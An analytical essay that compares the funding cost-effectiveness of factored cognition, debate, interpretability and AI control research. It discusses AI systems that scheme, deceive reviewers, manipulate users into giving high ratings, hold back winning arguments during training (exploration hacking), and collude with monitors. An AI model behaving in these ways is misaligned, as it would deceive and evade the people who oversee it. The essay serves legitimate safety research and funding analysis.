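# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of factored cognition, debate, interpretability and control research

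## The four research programmes being compared

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its funders include the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the British government's AI institute and companies such as Google DeepMind, according to Arb Research's 2025 review of the field. Whenever its budget grows, each funder must decide where to spend the next few million dollars.

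Factored cognition, debate, interpretability and control research are four candidates for that money. No published study computes the full benefit-cost ratio for all four. A funder comparing them has to know what each name covers and work from experiments on some of them, specialists' ratings and incomplete grant records.

### The oversight problem

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, so someone has to judge which outputs are good. For easy tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour, for instance by labelling an image. For harder tasks, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a still harder class of tasks, in which a person can neither produce the answer nor tell whether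 a given answer is right, because any flaw may be too subtle to find without help.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. The results of a transit plan, for example, take a decade to come in, so developers usually rely on a proxy that is easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system which optimises hard for that proxy may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

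Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page report concluding that new control software for a dam is safe to install, and a reviewer has one week to accept or reject that conclusion. The safety calculation on page 212 assumes that two water-level sensors never fail at the same time. The assumption is false because both sensors draw power from one cable, but the wiring diagram showing the cable is in an appendix 80 pages later. The reviewer will probably miss the error, and even if they noticed it, they could not tell from the text alone whether the system made it by mistake or knowingly.

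The reviewer's job gets harder as AI systems improve. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) saw no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, and they expect supervision to grow harder as a system pulls further ahead of its overseer. Their plan therefore uses AI systems to help with oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the resulting system of oversight. The dam reviewer may well have an AI assistant whose work also needs checking.

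### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means solving or checking a hard task by splitting it into small subtasks, each done with little context, and combining the answers. Ought, a research lab, was presenting the idea by 2018, and its project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces it with a thought experiment. You could clearly answer more in 15 minutes at a computer if you could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time but replies at once. If every copy can call on 100 copies of its own, the second layer holds 10,000 helpers and the third a million, but nobody works for longer than 15 minutes or needs to understand the overall task.

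For the dam report, the method breaks "is this software safe?" into smaller questions that a person can settle in one sitting. One worker checks whether the flood statistics match the public record. Another gets page 212 and the wiring diagram, and has to answer only whether two particular sensors can fail together. Other workers combine the answers into a verdict on each chapter, and the reviewer combines those verdicts. Christiano and colleagues sketched a similar decomposition for choosing between two transit systems, with branches for usefulness, cost and risk and several layers of questions below them. They noted that combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable.

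Factored cognition is attractive because every piece is small enough for a person to check. Ought also gives a practical reason, which is that if people record their deliberation as many small, explicit steps, developers can train a model to imitate the steps and then apply it repeatedly.

The sub-questions need to cover the whole question. If nobody thinks to give page 212 and the wiring diagram to the same worker, every sub-answer can be correct and the verdict still wrong. The same problem can affect training. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that when a decomposition neglects some aspect of a task, the system in training may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They hoped to have one AI system propose the decomposition and another look for omissions, but this moves the difficulty to the second system without removing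 it.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, with the reward going to the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors.

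For the dam report, one system defends the conclusion and its opponent attacks the weakest claim it can find, which is on page 212. The defender replies that each sensor has an excellent reliability record. The opponent then produces the wiring diagram, which the defender can't answer, and the judge has read only two of the 300 pages. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments about a question as a large tree, and a debate as a single path through it. If both debaters play well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the entire tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by seeing who wins.

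Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, which they call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The claim could fail if one debater is so much stronger that its opponent cannot refute its lies, though training two copies of the same model reduces that risk. The passages shown must also be genuine, and a debate over a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that judges may not understand the specialised concepts in an argument, and that people lack the time to judge a separate debate for each action of, say, a robot. Irving and colleagues propose to address the shortage of time by training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. They also expect developers to need the debate only in training, after which the system can simply state its answer.

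Debate and factored cognition are closely related. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, a training scheme built on factored cognition, and the 2023 survey records Richard Ngo's view that debate is a type of factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, an online essay series, treats both amplification and debate as proposals that use the idea. The two still differ in a way that matters to a funder. According to Christiano and colleagues, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion in amplification, while in debate the answers come from a debater with a position to defend. Factored cognition needs someone to ask the right questions, whereas debate relies on an adversary to find them, so its success depends on the adversary's skill and incentives. Arb Research gives debate its own entry, and keeping the two apart allows their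 evidence and funding to be counted separately.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research explains or predicts a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next piece of text. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer these computations completely. Others break the activations into components that match recognisable concepts, or build detectors for a single property such as deception. Arb Research also describes a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers give up on complete reverse-engineering and apply lightweight tools to concrete safety problems.

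An interpretability researcher would examine the model that wrote the dam report to see whether its activations represented the claim about the sensors as true or false while it was producing page 212. A reliable answer would distinguish a mistake from a deception, which reading the text can't do with certainty. It would help less with an honest mistake, because a model that is wrong about the wiring has no hidden record of the correct wiring.

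Shah and colleagues name three uses for interpretability: catching misaligned systems that pass ordinary tests by appearing aligned, testing whether a model's explanation of an answer matches the reasoning that produced it, and giving an overseer information about that reasoning. They wrote in 2025 that the field was still "quite nascent" and had not yet enabled applications like these. They class interpretability as an enabler, meaning research that strengthens other safety measures, which makes its benefits harder to separate from those of other programmes. Irving and colleagues, for example, suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The benefit of a better debate could then be credited to either debate or interpretability, and a funder who adds up the two programmes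 separately could easily count it twice.

### Control research

Control research asks how to limit the harm that an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. Shah and colleagues make it their second line of defence, after training. They borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for someone else. They restrict its access, log its actions and confine it to a closed software environment. A monitor that costs little to run screens everything the model does and passes the most suspicious cases to more capable and expensive monitors.

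In the dam case, a control researcher assumes the report may be deceptive. The model that wrote it cannot install software on the dam. A weaker model that the operator trusts checks the report for signs of sabotage, engineers run the new software on a simulated dam with both sensors switched off, and the old system stays ready to take over. These measures make an unsound report less dangerous, but they don't establish that the report is sound. That may be enough for a dam, but it is less clearly enough when the AI's output is an idea that people will act on for years.

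Researchers test such arrangements with control evaluations, in which a team deliberately prompts or trains a model to attempt some harm and records how often it succeeds. Collusion is a difficulty because monitors are often AI systems too. Shah and colleagues insist that a safety argument based on monitoring must hold up even if the monitors are misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they detect.

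The Singapore document of 2026 uses "control" more loosely, to cover monitoring and intervention after deployment in general, against misuse as well as misalignment. Its predecessor, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), uses the narrower sense, describing control set-ups that work even while the untrusted system is trying to subvert them. Only research of the narrower kind belongs in a comparison with debate and interpretability.

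### Methods close to factored cognition

Few researchers publish work under the name "factored cognition", so evidence about it often has to come from related methods, three of which need to be distinguished from it.

Iterated amplification (IDA) trains a model X with the help of a human expert. Given a question Q, the expert poses subquestions, copies of X answer them, and the expert combines the results into an answer A. Christiano and colleagues call this team of the expert and several copies of X Amplify(X). They train X to produce A directly from Q, then repeat the cycle with the improved X as the helper. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version as repeatedly training the model to imitate its amplified self. At first, X answers at random and the expert does all the work. Later, X copies the expert's simple answers, which lets the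 expert handle slightly harder questions, and X then learns to answer those too.

The decomposition need not be efficient. The argument is that if ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one copy alone, there is still something to learn from. But the trained model does not keep the decomposition. It answers in one go, perhaps by a quite different route, so the reviewer of the dam report would have no tree of small claims to inspect. Experiments on iterated amplification are therefore good evidence on whether splitting tasks can produce useful answers, but poor evidence on whether people can check the finished system's work.

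Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. Leike and colleagues begin with an agent that learns from a reward model, a model trained on a person's feedback to score behaviour. That agent then helps the person evaluate a more capable agent, which helps with the next one. To train a system that writes research papers, for instance, they would first train another to review whether the experiments were done correctly and the text reflects the results. They assume that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They called it an open question whether small errors by an early assistant grow into larger ones further up the chain.

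Leike and colleagues class the method as an instance of iterated amplification. It can serve as a proxy for factored cognition when the assistants answer separate subquestions about an output, as the workers on the dam report do. Having one assistant read all 300 pages and write a critique is AI-assisted review, and its success would be little evidence of whether workers who each see only a small piece could do the task.

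Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two on mathematics problems by having reward models pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. Process supervision did significantly better at every amount of training data, partly because checking only the final answer also rewards solutions that reach the right number by wrong reasoning. But process supervision is expensive because, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out, a human expert has to evaluate every step of every solution, or a formal verifier has to check each inference. The paper also defines compromises in which only every k-th step gets a label. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes semi-automatic labelling as another way to make the method cheaper.

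Factored cognition differs from process supervision in what its steps are, although Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* primer makes the two sound almost identical by describing process-based systems as built on task decompositions that people can understand. In process supervision, one model usually writes the whole chain of reasoning, and a checker may see all of it when judging a step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) cautions that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, except in strictly modular systems. Factored cognition is modular in that sense, because each sub-answer is an input to the next stage. Results on process supervision can therefore support one part of the case for factored cognition, that checking steps catches errors which checking results would miss. They don't show whether a hard task can be split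 into nearly independent pieces.

The Singapore document of 2025 uses "scalable oversight" for techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee more capable ones, and Shah and colleagues use "amplified oversight" in much the same sense. The term covers factored cognition, debate and much else. When a grant database or survey uses only this broad label, whoever sorts the entries has to judge what share to assign to factored cognition.

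## What cost-effectiveness means for research of unknown difficulty

A funder choosing among the four programmes needs to know their cost-effectiveness, meaning how much one more dollar given to each would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. This marginal benefit can be far below the average benefit of the dollars already spent. A programme with an excellent record may have little use for more money because earlier grants paid for its best projects. Coefficient Giving aims to shift money between causes until the last dollar does about equal good in each, at which point no further shift would help.

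### The three factors

Nobody can measure risk reduction per dollar directly, so funders break it into parts that they can estimate. Coefficient Giving created the usual framework, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours put it into numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done per dollar is a product of three ratios. With risk reduction as the good in question, they are:

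risk reduced per extra dollar = (risk reduced ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The ratios measure, in order, the value of solving the problem, its tractability and its neglectedness. "Share of problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once in a denominator and once in a numerator, so both cancel, as *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* also shows. This leaves risk reduced per dollar.

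Suppose that solving a problem would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Work on it now receives $10 million a year, and doubling that would solve a tenth of the problem. An extra $1 million, a 10 per cent increase, would then solve about 1 per cent of the problem and cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points.

All three ratios must refer to the same problem. 80,000 Hours warns that redrawing a problem's boundaries can make it look more or less pressing. A funder who credits factored cognition with the value of all scalable oversight, but counts only the few grants labelled "factored cognition", will get a misleadingly high ratio.

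### Why research needs its own model

The tractability ratio is the hardest to estimate. A funder can work out the cost of giving every child a laptop by multiplying the price of a laptop by the number of children. No such calculation works for research, because nobody knows how much work a discovery will take until someone has made it. Even solving part of the problem may not improve the estimate, since one remaining sub-question can contain nearly all of the difficulty.

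In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the value of research of unknown difficulty. He assumes that each problem is completely solved once spending reaches its difficulty, D, and that there is no benefit before then. The funder doesn't know D even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggests checking that the funder would give no tenfold range more than a 30 per cent chance of containing D.

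Someone who knows this little about D has no reason to think it is more likely to lie between $2 million and $4 million than between $4 million and $8 million. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly over doublings. If D lies between $1 million and $1,024 million, the range contains ten doublings, and D has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each. Raising total spending from $2 million to $4 million adds ten percentage points to the chance of success for $2 million. Raising it from $256 million to $512 million adds the same ten points but costs $256 million, a pattern economists call logarithmic returns.

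In symbols, if D lies between x and y, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x). Once researchers have spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is then

p ÷ (z × ln(y/z)),

where p is the probability that spending y in total would be enough. Being wrong about y does limited damage, because only its logarithm enters the formula. If one expert thinks the problem needs ten times as much work as it has had and another thinks a thousand times, they disagree by a factor of 100 about the effort but only by a factor of three about the value of the next dollar. An error in p carries through in full.

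Returns across a research programme with many problems can be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending brings about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt reaches this result by assuming that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, and that researchers begin with the easiest problems. American drug approvals fit this pattern. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs per year has stayed roughly constant while spending has grown exponentially, though he concedes that other causes may contribute.

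### From total spending to current spending

A research dollar often brings a discovery forward rather than causing one that would never have happened. Suppose the solution would arrive in a year when the field spends R. An extra dollar today then brings it forward by 1/R of a year, and if a solution is worth B per year, the gain is B/R. Cotton-Barratt adds this up over all the years in which the solution might come. He assumes that spending grows at a steady rate f, so that total spending to date is about R/f, with R now standing for this year's budget. The chance of success in any one year is then about p × f ÷ ln(y/z), and the sum of 1/R over future years comes to about 1/(f × R). The growth rate cancels, leaving

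marginal value ≈ (p × B) ÷ (R × ln(y/z)).

For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed spending of $5 billion a year, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. This gives about $22 of benefit for each dollar. The formula contains the framework's three factors, with B as the value, 1/R as the neglectedness and p ÷ ln(y/z) as the tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, so he took the match as some evidence for it.

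Unlike fusion, which would be worth having in any year, a safety method is worth little if it arrives after the catastrophe it should have prevented. Dividing by current spending still works with such a deadline if the programmes' budgets grow at similar rates. An extra dollar then helps only if it carries total spending past D in time, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the total at the deadline. If all budgets grow at the same rate, that total is the same multiple of today's budget in every programme. The value of early work also depends on how near the deadline is, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, but that is a question of timelines.

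For programmes that need similar multiples of past effort, the value of the next dollar is therefore proportional to the value of success times the chance of success, divided by current spending.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, Programme A receives $2 million a year, and its full success would be worth 1 unit of risk reduction. Programme B receives $50 million a year, and its full success would be worth 5 units. If both are equally likely to succeed, we can compare the value of additional funding by dividing each programme's value by its current funding, which gives 1/2 for A and 5/50 for B. The next dollar therefore does five times as much good in A, even though B's success would be worth more. This advantage disappears if A's chance of success is one-fifth of B's, say 10 per cent against 50.

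A's advantage also disappears as A grows. Once A receives $10 million a year, its next dollar does as much good as B's. A funder with $20 million of new money a year should therefore split it evenly, raising A to $12 million and B to $60 million, which does more good than giving it all to A or dividing it any other way.

### How quickly returns diminish

A's lead comes entirely from its small budget, and *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. The right weight depends on how quickly returns diminish, and logarithmic returns diminish fast. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors to each field, which may be a poor measure of progress.

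If A and B followed the same square-root curve, their next dollars would do equal good, because 1/√2 equals 5/√50. If marginal value fell more slowly than that, B's next dollar would do more good. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but that in 2021 it modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve on which marginal value is inversely proportional to spending to the power 0.375. On that curve, B's next dollar would do about one and a half times as much good as A's. GiveWell's charities mostly scale up known health measures, so there is little reason to apply its curve to research. The square-root result is harder to dismiss, since Shah and colleagues still called interpretability nascent in 2025.

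### Lumps, teams and researchers

Research progress is uneven. A programme may produce little for years and then one result that matters more than everything before it. The formula still applies because it gives an expected value. Nobody knows how much work the important result will take, so each dollar has some chance of producing it. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. But a funder can't judge such a programme by a few years of results.

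The smooth curve does not apply when people know that a project needs a minimum amount of work or money before it can succeed. Cotton-Barratt gives the case of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will predictably take 1,000 units of work, so the first 1,000 units have no chance of finishing it. A minimum team size has the same effect. If A cannot run a useful experiment on less than $3 million a year, an extra $500,000 buys nothing, while an extra $1 million may buy more than the formula predicts. The funder should then compare whole grants rather than single dollars. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales, but it is not sure, because early work also reveals whether a problem is worth pursuing. It thinks increasing returns are more common within an organisation than across a whole field.

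The value of extra funding also depends on whether there are good researchers to hire. In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Cotton-Barratt points out that doubling an area's budget wouldn't buy twice as many equally good researchers. If a 10 per cent larger budget yields only 5 per cent more research of the same quality, the next dollar is worth half what it would be if research grew in proportion to the budget. A shortage that affects all programmes equally doesn't change their ranking, but a shortage changes the ranking when one programme has trained people waiting for salaries and another has to train its specialists first, or when one programme can grow only by hiring another's best staff.

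### Money that another funder would have spent

Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders don't react to a grant until the problem is solved. He thinks this is about right in the very short term. Later, a grant may attract other funding by showing that an area is worthwhile, or displace it by using up the best opportunities.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that another funder would have paid for the next project in A, and that this funder will give the money to B if the project is already funded. A $1 million grant to A then has a 40 per cent chance of adding $1 million to A and a 60 per cent chance of adding it, in effect, to B. Its expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26 units, which is 2.6 times the value of a grant to B rather than five times.

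Funders can't always find out what other funders would do. Open Philanthropy describes a "giver's dilemma" in which two donors would each fill a charity's whole funding gap, but each does better by hiding that willingness and waiting for the other to pay. A small programme with two interested funders may therefore look neglected while both wait. A programme may also draw in donors who would have spent their money on something much less cost-effective. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* argues that such donors far outnumber those who already give well, so moving their money can do more good than a project's own cost-effectiveness suggests.

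### Research that also makes AI more capable

Safety research can speed up AI development in general, and a funder who thinks faster development is dangerous has to subtract that harm from the value of success. If A's success did 0.8 units of such harm, its net value would be 0.2, and the next dollar spent on A would do no more good than the next dollar spent on B.

A post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, which Hendrycks co-wrote, rates areas of safety research on importance, neglectedness and tractability, then assesses how much progress in each would also advance general capabilities. For honesty research, this can depend heavily on the goal. Training a model to be truthful includes making it more accurate, which improves its general capabilities. Training it only to state what it believes mostly avoids this, although lie detectors might still uncover hidden knowledge that developers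 could use to make the model more capable.

A safety method can also make a product less valuable. According to the same post, models trained to avoid gaining power might be less valuable commercially, and especially in war, which would make developers reluctant to use the method. A safety method that improves a product may do some harm by speeding up development and some good by being widely adopted. The three-factor formula has no separate term for either effect, so the funder has to include both in the estimate of value.

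### Hits-based giving and worldview diversification

Large funders have developed two policies for spending money when estimates are this uncertain. One is hits-based giving, in which a funder backs projects that will probably fail and expects a few very large successes to make up for the failures. Open Philanthropy explained the idea in 2016 with two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Open Philanthropy regarded them as equally promising because their expected values are equal. Its historical model was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, now widely credited with starting the Green Revolution, though Open Philanthropy acknowledged that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias.

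Hits-based giving follows from the formula, because a low p is acceptable if the value is high and the spending is small. Open Philanthropy said it would not require strong evidence, a high probability of success or the agreement of most experts, and admitted that this increased the risk of being overconfident and of listening mainly to friends. Hits-based giving can therefore justify considering a long shot, but a funder still needs some estimate of p to choose between long shots.

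Worldview diversification means dividing money among several sets of basic assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. The foundation argues that there is no neutral scale for comparing them. The four research programmes all belong under catastrophic risk and share one measure of success, and disagreements about debate and control are mainly about facts. Worldview diversification therefore gives no direct guidance on how to divide money among the programmes.

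A second argument for diversification does carry over. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that in fields like AI risk, a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year would achieve only about twice as much with ten times the money. He imagined ten options, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units in the best option and 1 in each of the other nine, splitting the money equally achieves 14. Putting it all into the best option gives that option ten times the money but only doubles what it achieves, to 10. Karnofsky noted that the conclusion fails if one option is better by orders of magnitude.

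However, *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objects that fixed, separate budgets commit a funder to inconsistent relative values. The funder may pay $10 million for a unit of benefit from one budget while refusing to pay $2 million for the same unit from another. Coefficient Giving can answer that its worldviews have no common unit. A funder with separate budgets for interpretability and debate cannot give that answer, and should let money move between them as its estimates change.

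### False precision

Critics can fairly question whether these estimates should be expressed as numbers at all. Cotton-Barratt's own figures for anti-ageing research changed by a couple of orders of magnitude between a conference talk and a later online post, a difference he attributed to having been in a more optimistic mood. The method of averaging can matter as much as the inputs. If a project costs $1 million and is equally likely to produce 1 or 100 units of benefit, its average cost per unit across the two outcomes is about $505,000, but its cost divided by its average benefit is about $20,000. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* warns that the two methods can differ by orders of magnitude when a project has a very small chance of huge value. Hits-based funders describe their best grants this way. Dividing cost by expected benefit is the right method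 for a funder who wants the most expected good, but the result then depends almost entirely on the probability of the best outcome.

A's fivefold lead over B is too small to rely on by 80,000 Hours' standard. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the scores differ by a factor of about 100, and it calls a factor of about 30 or less closer to a toss-up. Cotton-Barratt is more optimistic and thinks his modelling assumptions usually introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three. Errors of that size could still reverse the ranking if the estimate for A were three times too high and the estimate for B three times too low.

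Funders can't avoid the judgement by declining to write it down. A foundation that gives B 25 times as much as A is already acting as if B's next dollar were at least as good as A's. With logarithmic returns and the values in the example, this would require believing that A is at most a fifth as likely to succeed as B. Someone who puts B's chance at 50 per cent and A's anywhere between 20 and 40 per cent can favour A without settling on a number. If their range for A ran from 2 to 40 per cent, the choice would depend on where in that range the chance lay, and they might do better to pay for an experiment that narrows it.

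## How each programme is meant to reduce risk

The cost-effectiveness formula includes the value of a programme's success, which depends on how its results would prevent a catastrophe. A theory of impact is the chain of steps from a research result, through its adoption by a developer, to lower risk. Each step is an assumption that may be false.

A funder can estimate the chance that all of a programme's premises hold by multiplying their probabilities, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Three premises at 80 per cent and one at 30 per cent give a chance of about 15 per cent. Research that raises the weak premise from 30 to 40 per cent adds about 5 percentage points to that chance, while research that raises one of the others from 80 to 90 per cent adds about 2. The weakest premise is therefore the most likely to make a programme fail, and the one where the same gain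 in probability helps most.

### Factored cognition and the reliability of the whole

Factored cognition would give developers trustworthy judgements about work that nobody can check as a whole. Its theory of impact has four premises:

1. People can split the hard judgements that matter for safety into much smaller ones.
2. People, or models trained to imitate them, can check each small step correctly.
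3. The combined verdict is about as reliable as the separate checks.
4. Developers pay the extra cost, and use the verdicts to train their systems or to decide which ones to release.

Some long tasks can be split into small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed such a task, with fairly small language models doing most of the work. Using small models might reduce risk, because they are less likely to show the harmful behaviour that can arise in powerful ones. But the paper leaves open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or would take too much computation to split. Shah and colleagues also point out that an AI system may reach a conclusion from patterns in a huge dataset that have no short description in words. In that case, a worker has no small step to check.

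Safety research may be hard to check even when it is split into pieces. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how people and AI agents might estimate the probability that a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. One small part of that task is judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new system, and experts may disagree even on that. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

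The weakest premise is that the whole is as reliable as its parts. If a verdict needs 100 checks to be right and each has a 99 per cent chance, all of them will be right only 37 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, having three workers do each check and taking the majority answer raises the figure to 97 per cent. Voting doesn't correct an error that all three workers make. In the dam report, ten workers checking ten chapters would all go wrong if every chapter used the same faulty flood records.

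Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten research papers each offer evidence that a new system is not scheming. Suppose the reader starts at even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent papers would bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten depend on one untested theory of how AI agents behave, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which would bring the probability down only to 33 per cent. The overall assessment can therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

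According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods, including iterated amplification and debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated answers. They suggest borrowing techniques from safety engineering that map which pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer correlations to account for. Both ideas are proposals for research, so there is still little evidence for this premise.

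The last premise concerns the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to use a safety method. Developers do reject methods for this reason. Shah and colleagues, for instance, decided against designs that make an AI system pursue its target less intensely, because performance would fall too much. A developer could cut the cost of factored cognition by splitting tasks only during training, as in iterated amplification, but would then lose the tree of small claims.

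### Debate and the honest equilibrium

Debate has the same goal, a trustworthy judgement on work too hard to check directly, but its premises are about incentives. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, spell them out for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. With the developer's part added, the chain runs:

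1. When both debaters play as well as they can, honesty wins in all but a small fraction of cases.
2. Training brings the debaters close to that state, which game theorists call an equilibrium.
3. The system stays honest after release because the developer continues to train it.
4. Developers adopt the method, and use it where the few remaining errors cannot cause a catastrophe.

The premise that honesty wins depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. The best-known threat to this premise is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the argument goes wrong. Buhl and colleagues believe a newer form of debate avoids this problem, provided small changes in the debaters' probability estimates do not change the outcome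 much.

They have no comparable answer on whether training reaches the equilibrium. A debater might avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. If neither debater in the dam case ever mentioned shared power supplies, the judge could not reward the point and the models would not learn to raise it. The developer would see two skilled debaters and might conclude that training had worked. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to guarantee that a model is not holding back. They are optimistic about the research because the question is well defined. Researchers would only have to show that the model isn't forgoing a large reward, without first agreeing on what counts as scheming. They strongly expect the solution to need new techniques for examining a model's internals, so debate may depend on progress in interpretability.

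The last premise limits where debate is useful. Buhl and colleagues adopt Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting as one where ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. Here ρ is the largest loss a single bad decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining corrects it. If the training objective is perfect, the system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, grows no faster than ρ × k × √T. The bound on the average shortfall per decision therefore shrinks as T grows, and after 10,000 decisions it is a tenth of what it was after 100.

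Approving the dam software is a high-stakes decision, because one mistake could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues argue that research inside an AI company can be low-stakes if the agent works in a secure, isolated environment. But a year later, three of those four researchers wrote with Bowkis that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone caught the error. Some alignment research feeds directly into such assessments, and that research hardly seems low-stakes.

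Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong argument that a system is safe. But the sketch lists the missing pieces, so a funder can direct a grant at one of them.

### What interpretability would have to reveal

Factored cognition and debate both judge a system by what it writes. The case for interpretability begins with the possibility that a misaligned system writes exactly what an aligned one would:

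1. A model's internal computations contain information about its aims or reasoning that its behaviour hides.
2. Researchers can read that information reliably enough to act on it.
3. Developers do act on it, for example by holding back a model or correcting it.
4. Their response removes the danger and does not merely hide it.

Shah and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that deceptive and honest behaviour should come from different internal algorithms, even when the outputs look alike. The second premise is weaker, though how weak depends on what interpretability is used for. Shah and colleagues think low-confidence techniques are good enough to investigate why a model misbehaved, because the researcher only needs a hypothesis to test. Such techniques can also help people search for inputs that make a model fail, or serve as a first monitor that takes little compute. Releasing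 a model because its internals look safe requires far more confidence, and in 2025 they thought the field was very far from providing it.

Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of deceptive outputs and 1 per cent of honest ones, and one output in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million outputs, it will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The detector is useful for choosing which outputs a more careful monitor should check, because it cuts their number by 99 per cent. But fewer than one in 100 flagged outputs is deceptive, so a flag alone is a poor reason to withdraw a model.

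Finding a concept inside a model may also prove little. An advanced chatbot probably has many internal concepts about how its words affect a user's beliefs, and Shah and colleagues expect most of them to be harmless or useful. To distinguish a teacher's concept of persuasion from a manipulator's, researchers may need to understand the algorithm that uses it. The most ambitious hope is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. Shah and colleagues find this exciting but probably out of reach with 2025 techniques.

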